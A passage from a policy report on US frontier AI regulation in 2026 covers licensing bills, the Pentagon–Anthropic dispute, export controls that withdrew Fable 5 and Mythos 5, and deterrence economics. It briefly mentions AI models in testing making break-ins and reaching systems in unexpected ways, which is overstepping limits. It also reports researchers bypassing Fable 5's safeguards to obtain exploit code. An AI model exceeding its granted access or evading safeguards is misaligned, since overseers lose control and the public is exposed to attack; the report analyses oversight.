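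The draft also lets CAISI regulate how fast a company advances. CAISI could require a developer to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit the inputs to its research, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs look easier to enforce, because an inspector can count chips, whereas a company and a regulator could argue for months about whether a model is 20% or 60% more capable than the last one. A company's board or controlling owner normally makes these decisions, so the draft goes well beyond policing verifiable conduct.

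The SAFE AI Act's emergency stop power would begin almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators and standards might not be in place until July 2028. That is a long time to rely on an emergency power alone, given that the summer's break-ins happened only five months ago.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a tenth of the FRONTIER threshold. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Wilkins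 (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, explains that the company would also have to give the department complete access to its infrastructure, including data centres, and that the department could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology improved.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. According to Stan, it defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, covering systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some current models may already do that, so the final wording would determine whether the ban applied to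 a future technology or to products already on sale.

People who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", usually meaning dissolution. This would be a large change from the AI laws in force, which penalise only companies. Executives can treat a $1 million fine as a business expense, which they could not do with a prison sentence.

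| Bill | Main sponsors | Who checks the models | How the government controls them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE (draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, power to block releases, limits on the growth of capabilities |
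| Ban Artificial Superintelligence | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A new Department of AI | Immediate pause, then charters; permanent ban on superintelligence |

FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would all leave stronger state laws in place, a reversal six months after the Great American AI Act. All four bills have better prospects because the Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, and President Trump could veto any of them.

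### Dario Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports some of the same ideas, which would bind his own company. His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that would require frontier developers to accept risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

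The waiting period is more specific than anything in the SAFE draft, and an embedded evaluator could verify it by checking which models the researchers use. The evaluator would still need a definition of "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and lawyers, and withstand a two-month wait, more easily than a smaller competitor can. If every developer has to wait, the leading developer also has less reason to fear being overtaken.

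Anthropic's lobbying gives the charge some support. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

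The November plan would give officials power over Anthropic's own training runs and delay the use of its best models, so it seems an unlikely attempt at regulatory capture. The company's interest is a good reason to examine the thresholds and exemptions closely, but it doesn't show that the measures are bad. Legislators with no stake in Anthropic have proposed several of the same measures.

### Nuclear inspectors, drug approval and bank supervision

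The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power station. They work for the commission but have an office on site and can enter the control room without warning. They watch the operators, read maintenance records and check that the company has fixed earlier problems. The commission grades their findings by importance to safety, and a plant with poor grades gets more inspections. The commission also limits how long inspectors stay at one site, normally to seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

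Embedded evaluators in AI companies would copy this arrangement. It suits software that changes every month because inspectors already in the building don't need to wait for an application or a report. However, a nuclear inspector compares a plant with an approved design and decades of operating experience. Nobody has an equivalent design for a frontier model, so evaluators would often be discovering the hazards while they inspected.

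Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. It then runs trials, usually in three phases with growing numbers of patients, and submits the results. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within about ten months of accepting it for review. If the FDA refuses, the company can supply more data, appeal within the agency or eventually go to court.

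Many AI models would be replaced before a ten-month review ended. Drug trials also measure a fairly well-defined benefit and harm in a known group of patients, while a general-purpose model has millions of uses. The FDA's rules for changes to already approved products are more useful here. A drug maker needs prior approval for a major change to its manufacturing process, gives notice of a moderate one, and lists minor ones in an annual report. The maker of a medical device that contains AI can also get a plan for future updates approved in advance, and then make those updates without applying again.

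AI regulators could do the same by requiring approval for a new training run, notice of a significant new ability such as control of a user's computer, and a log entry for routine corrections. The July FRONTIER text has a simple version of this. It requires a new public report for a "substantial modification," a term officials must define. Developers would have an incentive to call every change minor, so someone would have to check a sample of the changes.

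Bank supervision is probably the closest match. Federal examiners work year-round inside the largest American banks and confidentially rate each bank on matters such as capital and management. They can tell a bank to correct an "unsafe or unsound" practice even if it has broken no specific rule, and they can issue formal orders if it fails to respond. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size after a series of scandals over the bank's treatment of customers, and it kept the limit until June 2025. That is a precedent for the SAFE draft's limits on growth, although a bank's assets are far easier to measure than a model's capabilities.

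Bank supervision deals well with products that change constantly, because examiners judge how a bank manages risk rather than approving each loan. But examiners can see a problem and still fail to make the bank fix it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Because supervision is confidential, the public also can't tell whether supervisors are being firm.

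### Cost, delay and new competitors

The direct cost of stricter regulation is small for companies of this size. The July FRONTIER text would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and a few dozen evaluators cost little compared with a $10 billion development budget. It would be harder to hire people who understand frontier models well enough to test them, because developers pay them far more than the government does. Congress could allow special salaries, as it has for some financial regulators, or let private verifiers do the work. If it did neither, evaluators would depend on the company's staff to explain what they were seeing.

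Delay is a more serious objection. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could hurt American competitiveness, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Late approval can also do direct harm, for example by keeping a model that finds software flaws away from the people who need to repair them. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the kill switch bill, replied that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." The comparison has some force if the public would otherwise reject the technology after an accident, but it doesn't help a company waiting for an overworked official. A better answer is a deadline like the FDA's 30 days for trials, after which the company can proceed unless the regulator objects. But an agency that runs out of time may approve a model it hasn't properly examined.

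Licensing can also protect established companies from new ones. Supporters of FRONTIER reply that its main duties apply only to companies that already spend heavily on AI, so smaller ones can build products without "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). This argument is convincing for a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, but less so for a company about to compete at the frontier, which would face the full requirements just as it began to threaten the leaders. The Sanders and Casar pause would be harder on such a company, because established developers could keep selling models they had already built unless the new department stopped them.

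### Politicised approval and private governance

An official with the power to approve models could refuse one for the wrong reasons. The SAFE draft gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. A president could use that control to punish a developer for criticising the administration, or to demand that a chatbot describe the administration more favourably. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts in the new department unfilled.

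Published standards, written reasons and court review make such abuse harder. They work best against a crude refusal, but if officials say that a model is dangerous and that the evidence is classified, a judge will be reluctant to overrule them, and the developer may give in long before the case ends.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI at the White House, proposed a different approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Ball argued that specialised bodies could revise their standards faster than a government agency, and that the scheme would keep politicians out of decisions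 about individual models.

The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored negligence, and the developers it had certified would then lose their legal protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid a body with a poor reputation. But it depends on officials being willing to revoke a licence that the largest AI companies rely on, which would also be a political decision.

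FRONTIER's verification organisations resemble Ball's private bodies, but the largest developers would have to use them. This requirement fixes a weakness in the voluntary version, which gives a developer that doesn't fear lawsuits little reason to join. The bill also leaves the emergency power with the government, which seems right because a private certifier can withdraw its approval but cannot order a company to switch off a model. How well the verifiers would do their own work depends heavily on who pays them.

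## What happened when Washington intervened in 2026?

The US government had no licensing law for AI in 2026 and owned none of the frontier developers, but it intervened in their decisions several times. Officials shut one company out of defence work, forced two of its models off the market, slowed a competitor's release and obtained voluntary promises from six companies. The developers mostly complied within hours or weeks, but in the first case the developer refused to remove two safety limits that the Pentagon wanted gone.

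### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

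Neither side disputed these facts in court, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin noted in her order that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might sabotage its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

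Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Several agencies blocked Claude the same day.

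The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Congress passed the first in 2010, mainly to protect military computer systems from hostile suppliers. It lets the secretary keep a company out of sensitive national security systems, but gives no power over civilian agencies or contractors' unrelated business. Lin suspended the measures in the spring and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded the statute. The case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. The day after Hegseth made the designation final, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

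The second statute, from 2018, sent the other case directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, citing the risk of interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing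 authorised work.

Lin's strongest point was that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. That answers the fear of sabotage during an operation, but is a weaker answer to the fear that Anthropic might train the next version differently, although the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before using it. Michael's friendly email also makes it hard to believe that officials were very worried about sabotage.

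The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of defence work, while Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban on agencies and contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

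Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it still did not accept the Pentagon's terms. The government still wanted Anthropic's products, and by April the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were reportedly using its Mythos model.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

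The company that moved its release from the 15th to the 1st could ignore the scheme, and a company that joined could still release its model even if officials disliked what they found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

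Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. The clause only stops agencies from using section 3 as a source of licensing power, although the White House has since treated it as a ban on licensing. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have by law, so the Commerce Department kept its power over exports and used it ten days later.

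Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. Liu wants federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, to assess the models independently, and wants the criteria for choosing trusted partners to be published. Keeping hacking tests secret makes sense because they could help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules for deciding which hospital or bank gets early access to a model.

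### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to help them defend software.

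At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under the government's export controls. It barred every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune by 12:25 the next morning.

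The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which explains the directive's reach. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic had a strong reason to obey first and object later. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

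The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards after Amazon researchers reported doing so. The researchers had obtained information about several software vulnerabilities, including code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had judged the underlying model too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. If those safeguards were failing, any delay gave attackers more time to use the model, so officials had a serious argument for acting before a full investigation.

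In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It argued that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfect, and that withdrawing a model over one narrow weakness would, if applied as a general rule, stop nearly all new releases. The company supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process.

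Later tests strengthened Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but it named the models, so others can repeat them. It also reported that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

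The government may have had other evidence. The Cairo Review considers it possible that classified information pointed to Chinese access to Mythos, but unlikely that this was the main reason. On the public evidence, a worldwide shutdown was out of proportion to the weakness Amazon found. Anthropic's complaint about procedure is even stronger, because even a justified emergency order should come with reasons the company can answer.

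On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company reported that the classifier stopped the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

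Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff would help officials test them. The company would tell officials quickly about serious new ways to bypass its safeguards, set aside staff and computing for joint research, and work with other developers on a voluntary security standard. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale considers how much new ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the bypass permits, and how easy it is to find and use. Such a scale could have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about how serious a bypass was.

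These promises give the government more of the information that a regulator normally lacks, but none of them gives officials a veto. The Commerce Department can still issue another directive.

Amazon was a shareholder without a general vote, so it could not have used its shares to withdraw Fable 5. Public reporting cited by The Cairo Review suggests that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to the weakness. That warning had far more effect than its shares could have had, although there is no evidence that Amazon wanted the model withdrawn.

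### The delay to GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

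The government's request to OpenAI had no published legal order behind it. OpenAI began a limited preview of the model on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them. OpenAI's own tests had found that the model's hacking abilities fell short of the "critical" level in its safety framework, so the government was asking for more caution than the company's rules required.

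OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but didn't want it to become permanent. It had reason to cooperate, since the Commerce Department had forced its main competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier. But Axios's source said OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before then.

CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, citing a source, that the government had given the company a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was right that OpenAI did not formally need permission, but the company had held back its model at the government's request and released it widely only after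 the government's tests.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and praised the government's technical abilities. He did not say whether the changes affected safety. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by people before the general launch, so some of the delay and some of the changes might have happened anyway.

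Dean Ball, by then a critic of the administration he had advised, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Officials had published no standard for OpenAI to meet and had no deadline for deciding. A customer left off the approved list had no obvious way to appeal. The licensing bills before Congress would create a formal process.

### The September accord and October's reporting requirement

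On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed the dates on 3 December at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. One of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, had written in a memorandum nine months earlier that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security.

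By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. The White House says the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). That description fits the summer's break-ins. The companies must have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

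The accord's pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, give it a narrow assignment and meet the first deadline. The board reviews might be more useful, because directors would have to examine the controls and could later face questions about what they had known. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might also break consumer protection law. These are indirect ways to enforce the pledges, but the accord could bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois law first requires them.

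The administration followed the accord with an incident-reporting requirement in October. Executive Order 14409 cannot make the requirement binding on developers, because it contains no duty to report incidents. A president can instruct federal agencies, but a private company has to obey only if a statute, a regulation made under one, or a contract requires it to. Unless the administration relies on an older statute or the terms of government contracts, a developer that ignores the requirement may displease officials but does not risk a fine.

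### Compliance without ownership

| Intervention | Legal basis | What officials wanted | What companies did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic | Two procurement statutes | Removal of two limits on military use | Refused and sued | Unresolved after nine months |
| Executive Order 14409 | President's authority over federal agencies | Early access to models with strong hacking abilities | Free to choose; Anthropic promised wider access | Up to 30 days for each model |
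| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive | Export controls | No access for foreign nationals | Withdrew both models worldwide | Hours to comply; 18 days until lifted |
| GPT-5.6 request | None published | A limited release | Delayed the general release | 13 days |
| September accord | Voluntary agreement | Auditors, internal controls and board reviews | Six companies signed | First deadlines after three months |

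The government changed the release of two leading developers' models within a month, without buying a share or appointing a director. This is strong evidence that a state can delay a release without owning the company. Anthropic obeyed the export directive the same evening but defied a Pentagon measure that could have cost it billions, so the size of the threatened penalty doesn't explain the results well. The directive was enforceable immediately and required only a temporary withdrawal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up limits that the company considered part of its purpose, and the company had time to go to court.

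The legal tools were poorly suited to the job. The supply-chain laws deal with sabotage and export controls with foreigners. The June directive became a worldwide stop order only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that could check might have kept selling the model to Americans, and its American staff could have kept using it internally. If Anthropic and its competitors now build nationality checks, the same directive will be less effective next time, even for an equally dangerous model.

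Improvised control has other drawbacks. The Cairo Review argues that every increase in Washington's leverage makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear losing access overnight. A company that depended on Fable 5 in June had reason to keep an alternative ready. If it chose a model that nobody can withdraw, the intervention may have moved some AI use beyond the government's reach.

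It is unclear whether the interventions made AI safer. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a technique that, according to the company's evidence, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. The changes to GPT-5.6 may have mattered more, but Altman did not describe them. Both reviews focused on whether outsiders could misuse a released model. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, which these interventions did not address. The accord's controls on models' access to other systems are more relevant to that problem, but their first deadline has not arrived.

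Five cases from one year are too few to predict how developers will respond in general. The cases are also closely connected, since one administration was behind them all and OpenAI's decision came just after Anthropic's shutdown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the sale. A company with less need for the government's goodwill might have resisted longer. Companies may also have accepted or refused private government requests without disclosing them.

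A delay of two or three weeks to a finished model is also weak evidence of how a company would react to an order to stop training for a year. Such an order would cost the company far more and give it far more reason to sue or move work abroad. No comparable state-owned developer faced the same demands, so the cases provide no evidence on whether ownership would have produced better or worse decisions. In the Pentagon dispute, however, a government with a majority of Anthropic's votes could have removed the two limits without going to court.

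## When do inspections and penalties change conduct?

Older industries offer better evidence than the events of 2026 on when companies obey a rule. Economists have a simple theory of when a penalty deters, and researchers have tested parts of it on thousands of factories, warehouses and nursing homes. There is no comparable study of AI companies, whose first dedicated rules are only about a year old.

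### Fines and the chance of detection

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the chance of conviction, and U is the satisfaction the offender gets from a given income. An offender who is indifferent to risk only has to compare Y with p × f. A company that reasons this way follows a rule when the expected penalty, p × f, exceeds the gain from breaking it.

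Suppose the invented developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and can gain $300 million by skipping a safeguard. A $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation, would not deter the company even if detection were certain, because the fine is far smaller than the gain. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum, would be $1.5 billion. That would outweigh the gain if the company thought it had more than a 20% chance of being caught and fined.

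An order taking the main product off sale for 18 days, the length of Washington's controls on Fable 5, could cost the company more than either fine. If the company sold nothing else, it would lose about $2.5 billion in sales. The damage would be smaller than that, because the company would spend less on computing and some customers would buy later, though customers who switched to a competitor might never come back.

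| Penalty | Cost to the company | Detection chance needed to outweigh a $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 20% |
| 18 days off sale, all sales lost | About $2.5 billion | 12% |
| 18 days off sale, half the loss recovered | About $1.2 billion | 24% |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would deter less than the EU's maximum penalty. Even a year-long breach would cost the company at most $365 million, so it would be deterred only if it expected to be caught at least 82% of the time.

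The gain is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and $300 million may be far too low for a company racing its competitors. If beating a competitor to market is worth $2 billion, a 3% fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain. The 3% is also a maximum, and a first offender would probably expect to pay less. A stop order has an advantage over a fine here because it interrupts the profits from the early release.

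In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of conviction has the same effect as doubling the punishment if the offender is indifferent to risk. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction, while those who dislike it respond more to the punishment. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes, which found that the chance of conviction usually mattered more. Individuals committed those crimes, which included burglary, and a board of directors may think about risk differently.

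Inspectors cost money, whereas a legislature can raise a fine almost for free. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few. This policy fails if an offender can't pay the fine.

### Harm larger than the company

Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because they can lose only what they have. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, since most of that loss would fall on other people.

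The largest AI companies can easily pay a $1.5 billion fine, so Shavell's problem affects them only when the harm is enormous. Suppose the invented developer has assets of $200 billion, and its model has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A $300 million safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $1 billion of expected damage, so it is well worth the price to society. But the company can lose only $200 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability by just $200 million. If it considers only its own money, it won't buy the safeguard.

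This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell showed that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so removes its liability entirely. The developer can spend $300 million on the safeguard and owe nothing, or go without it and face an expected loss of $400 million (0.2% of $200 billion), so it buys the safeguard. This works only if a court can determine what proper care was and whether the company took it, which is difficult when experts disagree about which safeguards a model needs.

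One remedy Shavell considered is to require companies to insure themselves. This works well if insurers can see what precautions a company takes and adjust the premium. If they can't, an insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. An insurer could fairly easily check who has access to a model's weights, but would struggle to judge whether a safety team had properly investigated a worrying result. The government could also require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can exclude smaller companies that ought to be allowed to operate.

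The other remedies are to extend liability to a parent company that can control the one causing harm, to threaten people with prison, and to require precautions directly. A direct requirement takes effect before the disaster and doesn't depend on what the company could pay afterwards. Shavell thought its main limit was that the regulator has to know which precautions to require.

### Randomised inspections

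The effect of inspections is hard to measure because regulators often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so simply comparing rates before and after inspections overstates their effect.

California's workplace safety regulator avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces. They counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make companies keep fuller injury logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous even as it becomes safer. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of claims by 26%, and the improvement lasted for at least the five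 years they studied. They found no loss of jobs or sales, though the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

Levine was too generous when he told Congress that the study was like a clinical trial. The Department of Labor noted in a review that the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw but not picked, so they had to build a comparison group by matching workplaces on features such as industry and region. The department rated the evidence "moderate".

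The same three researchers later studied a real lottery that the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had used to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, covers 13,251 workplaces in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those that OSHA picked had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

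The 3% figure probably understates the benefit of inspections, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it picked and, within three years, had inspected 24% of those it hadn't picked. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compares workplaces just above and just below the injury rate at which OSHA targeted them. It also finds a reduction, mainly in manufacturing. The evidence that inspections modestly reduce injuries is fairly strong, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

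Extra inspections can also achieve very little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which doubled the inspection rate at randomly selected plants. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator already concentrated on the plants it suspected, visiting some of them ten times a year and half of all plants less than once a year. The researchers' simulations suggest that an inspection the regulator chose cut three times as much pollution as a random one. Johnson and colleagues likewise calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better.

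Choosing which companies to inspect matters less in AI because there are few frontier developers. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of 8 million workplaces in 2016, whereas an AI regulator could keep staff at every frontier developer all year. The regulator would have difficulty recognising problems, though, because AI evaluators lack the long experience that factory inspectors rely on.

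### Who pays the auditor

Gujarat also produced the most useful evidence for AI policy. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions and report to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited auditors to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator strike off those who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and often paid less than it cost to take the measurements.

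*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half the plants kept the existing audit system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of these auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

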